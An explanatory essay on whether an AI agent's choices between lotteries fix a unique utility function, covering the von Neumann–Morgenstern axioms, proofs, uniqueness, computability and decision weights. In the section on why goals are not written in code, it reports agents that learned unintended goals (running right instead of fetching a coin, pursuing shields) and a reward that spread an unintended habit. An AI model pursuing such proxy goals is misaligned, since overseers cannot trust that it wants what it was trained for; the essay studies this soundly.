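# Do choices over lotteries fix a unique utility function for an AI agent?

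## The argument from choices between lotteries to a utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. Its central rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible result a number, its utility, representing how much the agent wants it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that result. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles with known odds obey certain axioms, the agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility according to some utility function, and any two such functions differ only in their zero and their unit. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that this is useful in practice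 because people may be unable to discover their precise utilities by introspection, and the theorem lets an observer work out the whole function from preferences between pairs of options.

That prospect appeals to anyone trying to learn what an AI system wants, and researchers already fit utility functions to language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the decision-theoretic notions of preference, utility and lottery to these models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains (religion, animals, countries and policy). Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted the held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Whether such a function belongs to the model or merely summarises its answers depends on an argument with several steps, which requires some vocabulary.

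### Outcomes, lotteries and chances

Suppose an assistant model writes reports for a firm. A task can end with a full report (A), a partial report (B) or no report (C). The assistant prefers A to B and B to C. It is indifferent between getting B for sure and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C.

A, B and C are outcomes. An outcome is a description of what the agent may end up with, complete in every respect the agent cares about. If the assistant also cared how long the user had to wait, "a full report" would cover several outcomes, such as a full report after a minute and a full report after an hour. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, avoids this complication at first by imagining an agent who ultimately cares only about certain rewards. The example likewise assumes that the assistant cares only about how complete the report is.

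A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated chance. The assistant's gamble is a lottery, and so is B for sure, which gives B a chance of 1. A search method that either finds every source or crashes is a lottery over A and C if its description includes the odds.

The stated chance is the probability written into that description. An agent's credence is its own degree of belief, and the two can differ. An operator may tell the assistant that a search method works 80% of the time while the assistant, based on what it learned in training, is only 60% confident that it will work. Expected utility can be calculated with either kind of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, many theorists read the probabilities as degrees of belief, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances. Their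 theorem takes the chances as given from outside the agent, and such probabilities are called extraneous probabilities. Many ordinary choices come without them. Buchak repeats an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten or being told the chance that it is.

### From a ranking to a scale

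The assistant's ranking of A over B over C is ordinal, meaning that it gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Any three numbers in descending order represent it equally well, such as 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto concluded that choices could never support more than a ranking, and that economists should stop talking about amounts of utility.

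Lotteries supply the missing distances. Put C at 0 and A at 1, which is as arbitrary as putting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100. If the assistant ranks lotteries by expected utility and is indifferent between B and the gamble, then B and the gamble must have the same expected utility:

u(B) = 0.8 × u(A) + 0.2 × u(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

B's utility is therefore four fifths of the way from C's to A's. If we had assigned 10 to C and 60 to A, B's utility would have been 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, which is again four fifths of the way up. Multiplying the old utilities by 50 and adding 10 gives the new ones. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every utility by the same positive number and then adds the same constant.

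This change of scale alters the ratios between utilities but preserves the ratios between their differences. A has 1.25 times the utility of B on the 0-to-1 scale and 1.2 times on the 10-to-60 scale, so it is meaningless to ask how many times better A is than B. But the step from B up to A is a quarter of the step from C up to B on both scales (0.2 against 0.8, and 10 against 40). The same is true of temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, since these temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but a rise of twenty degrees Celsius is twice a rise of ten on either scale.

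For this argument, a utility function is determinate when it is fixed up to a positive affine transformation. Ratios of utility differences are then facts about the agent, but the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. Buchak accordingly denies that features such as the zero point count as "real" facts about an agent's utilities. A determinate utility function also leaves open how strongly the agent cares overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two travellers who have identical preferences over three holidays and a lottery between them. The holidays may range from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Likewise, two assistants that both assign B a utility of 0.8 need not care equally about reports.

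To predict what the assistant will do under risk, an overseer needs to know the distances between outcomes as well as their ranking. A second assistant could have the same ranking but assign B a utility of 0.5. Suppose both assistants can choose between a partial report for sure and a bolder method with a 70% chance of a full report and a 30% chance of nothing. The bolder method has an expected utility of 0.7, so the first assistant, for which B has a utility of 0.8, chooses the partial report, while the second chooses the bolder method. An overseer who knew only that both rank A over B over C could not have predicted either choice.

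The *Normative Theories* entry makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and free 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it 4.4. If only the order of the utilities mattered, both sets of numbers would describe the same walker, and expected utility theory would imply both that the walker should take the umbrella and that the walker should leave it.

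The distances between utilities also summarize many preferences. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short post on the use of such theorems in AI safety, says the interesting part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is that one number per outcome encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries. In the example, two of the three numbers are set by convention, so the one measured number, 0.8, determines every choice between lotteries over A, B and C. It implies, for instance, that the assistant prefers an even chance of A or C (0.5) to a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of C (0.48), though nobody has offered it that choice. If C were something worse than a missing report, such as the loss of the user's data, the overseer could infer from the same figure that the assistant would accept any risk of that loss below 20% to turn a partial report into a full one.

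### Preference and choice

So far we have taken the assistant's preferences as given, but an observer sees only its choices, and the relation between the two is contested. On one view, which economists call revealed preference theory, preferring A to B is just being disposed to choose A over B. According to the *Decision Theory* entry, most philosophers and decision theorists instead think preference is a kind of judgement that explains choice.

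An agent's choice does not always reveal its preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that an agent who is indifferent between two options still has to take one, so a random choice looks like a preference. Someone who takes an apple because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax has not shown a preference for apples over real bananas. Similarly, no single choice can show that the assistant is indifferent between B and the gamble. An observer has to vary the chance of A and find that the assistant takes B when the chance is below 80% and the gamble when it is above.

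A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it computes a score for each possible next token. When an experimenter makes the model answer with a single token, such as the label of an option on a menu, that token is its choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule for selecting this token is exactly a model of human choice that McFadden published in 1972, in which choices come from fixed average utilities plus random error. On that reading, the scores on the labels serve as utilities. But when the experimenters swapped the labels or positions of identical investment portfolios, models often weighted the portfolios differently. So a model's choice of a label does not by itself establish a preference between the options that the labels stand for.

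### Why the goal is not written in the code

Reading the code of a modern AI agent, a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight, does not reveal what it values. This does work for some older software, such as a traditional chess engine, because its programmers wrote the formula it uses to score positions and anyone can read it. Modern agents are trained instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, on examples, while a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections until performance improves. In the stage called reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The code contains the learning algorithm and the training set-up contains a rule for the reward, but neither lists what the finished system will pursue.

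We also cannot assume that the system pursues the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not be used to distinguish them. The agent's runs also fit the goal "go to the tall wall at the end", so the team ran further experiments to distinguish that goal from "go right".

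In that game, nothing in the training levels let the agent tell the goals apart. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a case where the agent's training did include such evidence. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. It ate some apples and never earned anything for picking up a shield, so its experience was enough to distinguish the goals. But in short episodes monsters were almost always present, and an agent that pursued shields as a goal would have done well, which made it possible for the agent to learn that wrong goal.

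OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case in a commercial product. It traces the models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the habit also grew in samples without the personality. A verbal tic is hardly a goal, but the company had neither intended this one nor noticed that it was rewarding it.

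Training can nevertheless produce agents that choose consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and some in two with different targets. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, mostly in pairings it had not encountered before, and recorded which object it reached first. Using one score per object, they correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. The training objective did not require this consistency. The first stage's target also still influenced agents after the second stage, and where the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final values considerably. Learning what such an agent values therefore requires observing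 its behaviour, not just reading the last reward its trainers used.

### The four premises

Choices between lotteries then seem like a good way to measure the assistant's utilities, since they appear to show how strongly it prefers one outcome to another as well as how it ranks them. The argument from its choices to a utility function goes as follows.

1. The stated chances are the weights that the agent uses when it evaluates a lottery.
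2. The agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
3. The agent's behaviour shows its preferences.
4. The function that represents those preferences is the agent's own utility function.

Therefore the agent has a determinate utility function, and its choices between lotteries reveal it.

In the example, the observer records that the assistant takes B when the gamble offers less than an 80% chance of A, and takes the gamble when it offers more. The premise about behaviour lets the observer infer that the assistant is indifferent at 80%. Given the premise about the axioms, the theorem guarantees that some utility function fits this indifference and all the assistant's other preferences, and that no essentially different function does. The observer also needs the premise about weights to get from the indifference to a utility of 0.8 for B. If the assistant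 treated a stated 80% as though it were 70%, the same indifference would put B at 0.7. The resulting function describes the assistant's preferences, and the last premise lets the observer treat it as a description of what the assistant wants, and how much. This does not require the figure 0.8 to be stored anywhere in the network.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out a similar argument. In that argument, a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so a utility function represents them. This function is the agent's "true utility function", so a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Both arguments assume that the function representing an agent's preferences is the agent's own utility function. In Buchak's terms, the textbook's argument belongs to the normative use of decision theory, which concerns how one ought to choose, while the argument about the assistant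 belongs to the interpretive use, which concerns what an agent's actions reveal about its mind. The premise that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms therefore needs different support in each case. A proof that rational agents have transitive preferences would support the textbook's premise, but the observer of the assistant needs evidence that training produced an agent with such preferences.

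## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. The basic relation is "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q if it finds p at least as good as q but not the reverse, and it is indifferent between them if it finds each at least as good as the other.

The axioms also use mixtures, which combine two lotteries into one. For any lotteries p and q and any chance α, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q gives each outcome α times its chance under p plus (1 − α) times its chance under q. If p gives a full report (A) for sure and q gives a partial report (B) for sure, then 0.3p + 0.7q gives a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B.

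### The axioms

Authors word the axioms differently. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, which documents a computer-checked proof, use conditions that amount to these four:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, the agent finds p at least as good as q, or q at least as good as p, or both. For example, the assistant can compare a 37% chance of a full report with a 45% chance of a partial one.
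2. Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. For example, an assistant that prefers a full report to a partial one and a partial one to none (C) also prefers a full report to none.
3. Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then for some chance α the agent is indifferent between q and αp + (1 − α)r. For example, the assistant is indifferent between B for sure and an 80% chance of A with a 20% chance of C.
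4. Independence: for any r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r. For example, if the assistant prefers a partial report to a 70% chance of a full one, it still does when both options carry the same 10% risk that the server fails and the user gets nothing.

Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. Suppose the assistant prefers a full report (A) to a partial one (B), but would never accept any risk of losing the user's data (D), however small, to get A instead of B. It then prefers B to every gamble between A and D that carries any chance of D. This violates continuity, because no probability of A makes the gamble exactly as good as B.

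Independence has to hold in both directions, from the original lotteries to the mixtures and back. An agent could prefer A for sure to any lottery over A and C with some chance of C, and be indifferent among all those lotteries. This agent satisfies the first three axioms, and whenever it finds p at least as good as q, it also finds the mixture containing p at least as good as the one containing q. But no utility function fits it, because if A had more utility than C, a 60% chance of A would have to be better than a 50% chance, and the agent is indifferent between them. The agent fails the axiom in the other direction. It finds C at least as good as an even chance of A or C, so the axiom would require it to find C at least as good as A, but it prefers A.

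The theorem also assumes that a compound lottery, one whose prizes are themselves lotteries, reduces to the simple lottery with the same overall chances. Authors often leave this assumption implicit. Suppose a tool tosses a fair coin, then runs the assistant's 80% gamble on heads and returns nothing on tails. The overall chance of a full report is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the assistant has to treat this as a plain 40% chance of A.

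This assumption is easy to miss because it can be part of the definition of a lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines a lottery as a function that assigns a probability to each outcome. Under that definition, the coin toss followed by the gamble is the same function as the plain 40% chance, so the agent cannot rank them differently. An agent that dislikes waiting through two draws can express this dislike only if the outcomes include the waiting. The assumption could fail for a language model, which receives the two arrangements as different text and could respond to them differently.

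### Building the utility function

The proof builds the utility function from matching chances. With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, which are A and C for the assistant. If the assistant were indifferent between these two, it would be indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant function would represent its preferences. Otherwise, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

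We next need to show that the assistant always prefers a higher chance of A. Take G, the gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, and compare it with a gamble that offers an even chance of each. Since the assistant prefers A to C, independence lets us mix both with C, so it prefers 0.8A + 0.2C to 0.8C + 0.2C. In other words, it prefers G to C. Now mix each of these with G:

(3/8)G + (5/8)G is better than (3/8)C + (5/8)G.

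The left side is G. The right side gives A with probability 5/8 × 0.8 = 0.5, so it is the even gamble. The assistant therefore prefers an 80% chance of A to a 50% chance, and the same reasoning works for any two chances.

By continuity, the assistant is indifferent between B and some gamble on A and C. Only one gamble can match B in this way, because the assistant prefers one of any two different gambles on A and C to the other, so it cannot be indifferent between B and both. The matching chance is 0.8, so we set u(B) = 0.8.

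Some versions of continuity do not mention indifference and require only that if the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. Finding the matching chance then takes more work. Li's proof takes the set of all chances of A at which the gamble beats B and considers its lower boundary. If the gamble at the boundary were better than B, then by the axiom it would still be better at some lower chance. If it were worse than B, it would still be worse at some higher chance. Both contradict the choice of boundary, so the assistant must be indifferent there.

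Independence extends this one measurement to every other lottery. Consider a 20% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. We can write it as an even mixture of B with a remainder that gives A a 40% chance and C a 60% chance. The assistant is indifferent between B and G, so by independence we can replace B with G inside the mixture without making it better or worse. The result contains only A and C, and its chance of A is

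0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The expected utility of the original lottery is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0, which is also 0.6. The two numbers match because replacing each outcome x with a gamble that has a chance u(x) of yielding A makes the total chance of A the sum of each outcome's chance times its utility, which is the definition of expected utility. If there are more outcomes, we replace the intermediate ones in turn. Every lottery is therefore as good as the gamble on A and C whose chance of A equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the assistant prefers higher chances of A, it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

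Utility here is defined as the quantity whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined it this way.

Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove both directions for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes. Independence holds, for example, because mixing p and q with r multiplies both of their expected utilities by α and then adds the same amount to each, so their order cannot change. One genuine violation of any axiom therefore shows that no utility function represents the agent's preferences by expected utility.

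### Why the function is unique

Suppose another function v also represents the assistant's preferences by expected utility. The assistant is indifferent between B and G, so v has to give them the same expected utility:

v(B) = 0.8 × v(A) + 0.2 × v(C) = v(C) + 0.8 × [v(A) − v(C)].

Once we have chosen v(A) and v(C), we have no freedom left over v(B). The same equation holds for any other outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.8:

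v(x) = [v(A) − v(C)] × u(x) + v(C).

The number in brackets is positive because the assistant prefers A to C, so v is a positive affine transformation of u.

For example, take v(A) = 15 and v(C) = 5. Then v = 10u + 5, and B gets 13. The step from C to B makes up the same share of the step from C to A on both scales:

| | A | B | C | (B − C) / (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 |
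| v = 10u + 5 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |

If we gave B a utility of 12 instead, the ratio would be 0.7, and the numbers would represent an agent that is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A. One of Li's examples gives 5, 3.5 and 1 as a rescaling of 1, 0.7 and 0, but the ratio for the new numbers is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, so they represent an agent with different preferences. The middle number should be 3.8.

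Uniqueness also gives two observers a way to compare their results. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, writes out the conversion between any two scales, u and u*. Pick two options R and S between which the agent is not indifferent. Then u* = au + b, where

a = [u*(S) − u*(R)] / [u(S) − u(R)] and b = u*(R) − a × u(R).

Suppose one observer assigns utilities of 15, 13 and 5 to A, B and C, and another assigns 100 to A and 0 to C. From A and C we get a = 100 / 10 = 10 and b = 0 − 10 × 5 = −50. The second observer should therefore find a utility of 10 × 13 − 50 = 80 for B. If the second observer's measurements give 70, at least one observer has made a mistake, or the agent's preferences differed between the two sets of measurements.

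The theorem proves that some utility function represents the agent's preferences by expected utility, and that only one function does so, apart from the choice of zero and unit. It does not prove the much stronger claim that no other numbers represent those preferences under any formula. That claim is false, since ranking lotteries by the square of their expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale gives the outcomes different values (1, 0.64 and 0) but leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged. Li's statement of uniqueness requires both functions to represent the preferences through the expected-utility formula, so it does not apply to functions used in some other formula.

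So the theorem fixes the assistant's ratio of 0.8 only if we have already decided to combine utilities with probabilities by taking expectations. That decision needs a separate defence before 0.8 can count as a fact about how much the assistant wants a partial report.

### Mixture sets

The proof uses very little information about lotteries. In 1953 the mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor replaced them with a more abstract structure, now called a mixture set or mixture space. It is any collection of things in which we can combine any P and Q with any weight α between 0 and 1 to get another member of the collection. The combinations have to satisfy three conditions:

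- 1P + 0Q = P. Giving P all the weight yields P.
- αP + (1 − α)Q = (1 − α)Q + αP. The order of the two ingredients makes no difference.
- α[βP + (1 − β)Q] + (1 − α)Q = αβP + (1 − αβ)Q. When we mix a mixture again, the weights multiply.

The last condition contains the assumption about compound lotteries. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it equates the coin toss followed by the 80% gamble with a 40% chance of A. Parsert and Kaliszyk derive the corresponding equation as a lemma from their definition of a lottery, whereas Herstein and Milnor make it an explicit condition.

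The mixture-space theorem, as Lopez-Wild presents it, is that a complete and transitive preference relation on such a set satisfies independence and continuity if and only if some function v represents it and is linear, meaning that

v(αP + (1 − α)Q) = αv(P) + (1 − α)v(Q).

The function v is again unique up to a positive affine transformation. When the set consists of lotteries over finitely many outcomes, we recover the usual theorem by defining each outcome's utility as the value v assigns to getting it for sure. We can then apply linearity repeatedly to show that the value of a lottery equals the expected utility of its outcomes.

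The abstract version does not need a best or worst option. Any two options that the agent does not rank equally can supply the zero and the unit, and gambles then fix the utility of options outside that range as well. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between no report for sure and a 90% chance of a full report with a 10% chance of losing the user's data (D). Keeping C at 0 and A at 1 gives

0 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × u(D), so u(D) = −9.

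Suppose E is a full report in which a human has checked every source, and the assistant is indifferent between A for sure and a 40% chance of E with a 60% chance of C. Then 1 = 0.4 × u(E), so u(E) = 2.5. Adding D and E to the set of outcomes leaves the utility of B at 0.8.

The three conditions don't require α to be a chance. It could be the proportion of one paint in a blend of two, since proportions also multiply when a blend is blended again. A customer whose preferences between blends satisfied the axioms would have a linear utility function over blends, although independence is hard to believe here because someone who likes green may like neither blue nor yellow. The mathematics is the same for paints and gambles, so it cannot establish that α measures how likely an agent thinks an outcome is. In the argument about the assistant, that comes from the separate premise that the stated chances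 are the weights the agent uses.

### Preferences over every lottery

With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners give A, B and C with certainty. The triangle contains uncountably many lotteries, too many to list, and completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two or be indifferent between them. This is a large assumption for a trained model. Experimenters can offer only finitely many choices, and even the set of all possible prompts is countable, so most lotteries in the triangle have no written description to show the model.

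For n outcomes, not all equally good, an observer needs only n − 2 matching chances once the best and worst outcomes have been assigned 1 and 0. The observer can infer all the other preferences from these few numbers only because the axioms hold over the whole continuum of lotteries. If the assistant had no preference at all in some part of the triangle, the observer could not infer from its indifference between B and G what it would do there.

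A matching chance might also be an irrational number, which no finite series of choices can pin down exactly. This raises the question of whether an observer could work out the utility function, even with unlimited access to the agent's preferences. Lopez-Wild notes that the classical proof does not settle this, because it shows that a matching chance exists without giving a procedure for finding it.

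A series of choices can closely approximate the matching chance for a single outcome. Suppose the assistant chooses B over a gamble that gives a 50% chance of A and otherwise C. The matching chance is then above 50%. If the assistant chooses B again when the chance of A is 75%, but takes the gamble at 87.5% and at 81.25%, the matching chance lies between 75% and 81.25%. Each choice halves the interval, so after ten choices it is less than 0.1 percentage points wide. But if a gamble happens to be exactly as good as B, no finite number of checks can distinguish indifference from a preference too slight to have shown up so far.

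Lopez-Wild's computable version of the theorem does not require the observer to recognise indifference. It assumes that preferences are continuous and that for each simple gamble (one with finitely many possible outcomes and rational chances) one algorithm can list everything strictly better and another everything strictly worse. The observer can use these lists to narrow down a utility to any desired precision. If B eventually appears among the options better than a 79.9% chance of A and among those worse than an 80.1% chance, B's utility lies between 0.799 and 0.801. If the preferences also satisfy independence, they have a computable utility function, which the observer can calculate from them. The result covers many infinite sets of outcomes, including all sums of money on the real line. A converse holds under an extra condition on the set of outcomes (computable compactness), and Lopez-Wild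 leaves open whether that condition is necessary.

This answers a worry about measurement in principle, but "computable" allows any finite amount of time, so the procedure could be too slow to be practical. The observer also needs access to preferences over the entire space of gambles and has to assume that they satisfy the axioms, because a finite number of comparisons can reveal a violation of independence but can't rule one out.

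### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Parsert and Kaliszyk first published their proof, written for the assistant Isabelle, in 2018. Li published proofs of existence and uniqueness for another assistant, Lean, in 2025.

Such proofs make clear which assumption each step needs. In Parsert and Kaliszyk's version, completeness, transitivity and independence are enough to show that the agent prefers a higher chance of the better of two options. Continuity is needed only later, to guarantee that some chance makes a gamble between the two exactly as good as an option ranked between them. So the assistant that refuses any risk of losing data could still prefer better odds to worse ones in every gamble, even though no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. Li splits independence into an axiom about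 strict preference and one about indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual if-and-only-if axiom.

The continuity axiom printed in Li's paper is too strong. If p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r, with a chance of p strictly between 0 and 1, to be strictly better than q. This fails when p and q are the same lottery. If both are A for sure, and r is a worse outcome C for sure, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C to be better than A itself, while independence implies that A is better than every such gamble. An agent with any strict preference therefore cannot satisfy all the printed axioms, so the existence proof covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. The axiom should apply only when the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r. Lopez-Wild's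 printed version of continuity needs the same correction.

The classical theorem is not in doubt, but the case shows that a proof assistant will accept a valid derivation from axioms that hardly any agent can satisfy. A good safeguard is to prove that the intended agents do satisfy them, and Parsert and Kaliszyk's converse does so for every agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility. Li reports a similar check of all the axioms, but the code printed for it covers only independence. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used this safeguard on a different representation theorem, and a simple example in Lean showed that they had first written one of their conditions too strongly. They also caution that a clean report from the checker means only that a theorem's assumptions are visible in its statement, not that it has none.

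Li presents the 2025 formalisation as a foundation for AI alignment, including learning reward functions from preference data. However, the printed function that should construct utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. Li also assumes as an axiom, without proof, that a reward model that fits suitable preference data has complete and transitive preferences. The formalisation therefore doesn't show that a trained agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Evidence for that would have to come from the agent's behaviour or internal workings.

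## Extraneous probabilities and the objection to relying on them

The assistant is indifferent between a partial report (B) and a gamble described as an 80% chance of a full report (A) and a 20% chance of no report (C). The observer takes B's utility of 0.8 from that description. The assistant's choices show the indifference, but not that the assistant gives A a weight of 0.8 when it considers the gamble. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't show this either, because the probabilities are extraneous, meaning that the theorem takes them as given.

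*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, has a chapter titled "Axioms with Extraneous Probabilities". In the introduction, Fishburn concedes that the part of the book on expected utility takes the probabilities "as given", and he says that a later derivation of them from axioms partly rectifies this. He interpreted all the probabilities in the book as a person's degrees of confidence, so "extraneous" does not mean "objective" here.

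Eleven years later Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of theories of choice under uncertainty, used the term "extraneous scaling probabilities". These are the probabilities of a random device, such as a roulette wheel, that the theorist uses as a measuring instrument. In a 1963 theory by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, for example, the device measures credences. Suppose the assistant is indifferent between getting A if a certain server is online (and C if not) and getting A with a 70% chance on the wheel (and C otherwise). On this theory, its credence that the server is online is 0.7.

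According to Fishburn, David Krantz and colleagues objected in 1971 that such theories assume the device's probabilities instead of deriving them from preferences. This objection concerns how much a theorem can explain. An observer of an AI agent also has reason to question whether the resulting utilities are correct, because the agent may weigh outcomes by numbers other than the stated chances, doubt that it will receive the lottery's stated prizes, or care about the chances themselves.

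### Decision weights that differ from stated chances

If the assistant gives A a weight of only 0.6 when the stated chance is 80%, its indifference implies that B has a utility of 0.6. The observer's figure of 0.8 therefore overestimates how close a partial report comes to a full one.

According to *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015), experiments suggest that people often care more about the difference between no risk of a loss and a very small risk than about an equal difference between two large risks. Rank-dependent utility theory models this pattern with a function w that converts chances into decision weights. The agent ranks a lottery's outcomes from best to worst. The best outcome gets the weight w(p), where p is its chance. Each other outcome gets w(chance of it or anything better) minus w(chance of anything better), so the weights always sum to 1.

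An assistant with w(p) = p^2.29 and utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C is indifferent between B and an 80% chance of A, because w(0.8) is about 0.6. An expected-utility maximiser that assigns B a utility of 0.8 is also indifferent between them.

An observer might look for a difference by scaling both options down. The independence axiom implies that if B matches an 80% chance of A, then a 50% chance of B matches a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. The rank-dependent assistant passes this test. A chance q of B is worth 0.6 × w(q) to it, and a chance 0.8q of A is worth

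w(0.8q) = 0.8^2.29 × q^2.29 = 0.6 × w(q).

The two are equal for every q. The observer could run thousands of these comparisons and find that the assistant always behaves as though B had a utility of 0.8. This happens because w is a power of p. With most other weighting functions, some of the rescaled choices would come out differently.

What gives the assistant away is a lottery that cannot end in C. Offer it an even chance of A or B. The weight of A is w(0.5), or about 0.204, and B gets the remaining 0.796, so the lottery is worth

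0.204 × 1 + 0.796 × 0.6 ≈ 0.682.

The assistant values the even lottery the same as a chance p of A (with C otherwise) when p^2.29 = 0.682, which gives p ≈ 0.85. The expected-utility maximiser values the even lottery at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, the same as a 90% chance of A. An observer who relied on the 0.8 would therefore wrongly predict that the assistant prefers the even lottery to an 88% chance of A.

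The rank-dependent assistant violates independence because it is indifferent between B and the 80% gamble but not between the mixtures formed by combining each with an even chance of A. The premise that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms therefore excludes it. But an observer can detect the violation only if the tests include lotteries that reveal it, and many experiments an observer would naturally run offer only a chance of one prize or nothing.

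### Why coherent credences match stated chances

A decision weight need not be a belief. If the 0.6 were the assistant's credence that it will get A, it would have to be coherent with the assistant's other credences. Suppose the gamble is a draw from five numbered tickets with equal stated chances, and tickets 1 to 4 yield A while ticket 5 yields C. If the assistant's credence in an event depends only on the event's stated chance, it must have the same credence in drawing each ticket. Coherence requires the five credences to add up to 1, so each is 0.2, and the credence in drawing one of the first four is 0.8 rather than 0.6.

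The same argument works for any chance that is a fraction. A chance of m/n is the chance of drawing one of m tickets from n equally likely ones. Each ticket must get credence 1/n, so the m tickets together get m/n. An irrational chance lies between fractions that are as close together as we like, so the credence in it must also equal the chance. Additive credences that depend only on the stated chance must therefore equal it.

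An assistant could still have a credence of 0.6 in the first four tickets for some other reason, perhaps because it distrusts low numbers. Its credence in ticket 5 is then 0.4, while the two of the first four in which it has least confidence have at most 0.3 between them. If it wants A, it will prefer a lottery that gives A on ticket 5 to one that gives A on either of those two. An observer can look for this choice of a 20% chance of A over a 40% chance.

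Under this norm, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Stefánsson and Bradley defend it with a similar case. Alice wants $100 and knows that one free lottery gives her a 30% chance of winning it and another gives her a 20% chance. If her credences are reversed, she chooses the worse lottery. They think this defence is better than arguing that she would lose money in the long run, because that loss is guaranteed only over an infinite series of lotteries, and she may play just one.

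The principle does not apply when an agent has other evidence about the draw, such as a reliable oracle's report that a fair coin will land heads. The agent should then use that evidence. An assistant that could predict the random number generator's output would have evidence of this kind. The principle also covers only chances that the agent knows, and an agent does not know a chance stated in a prompt if it has reason to think the stated number is false.

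So if the assistant gives a stated 80% chance a weight of 0.6, either its credences are incoherent, they depend on something besides the stated chance, or the weight is not a credence at all, as in rank-dependent theory. The additivity argument does not count against a rank-dependent assistant, which can be exactly 80% confident of getting A and still give it a weight of 0.6.

### Measuring utility without stated chances

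In 1996 the decision theorists Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a method that measures utility correctly whatever weights the agent uses. Their trade-off method requires no known probabilities, only an event that the agent regards as neither certain nor impossible, and outcomes that the observer can adjust in small steps.

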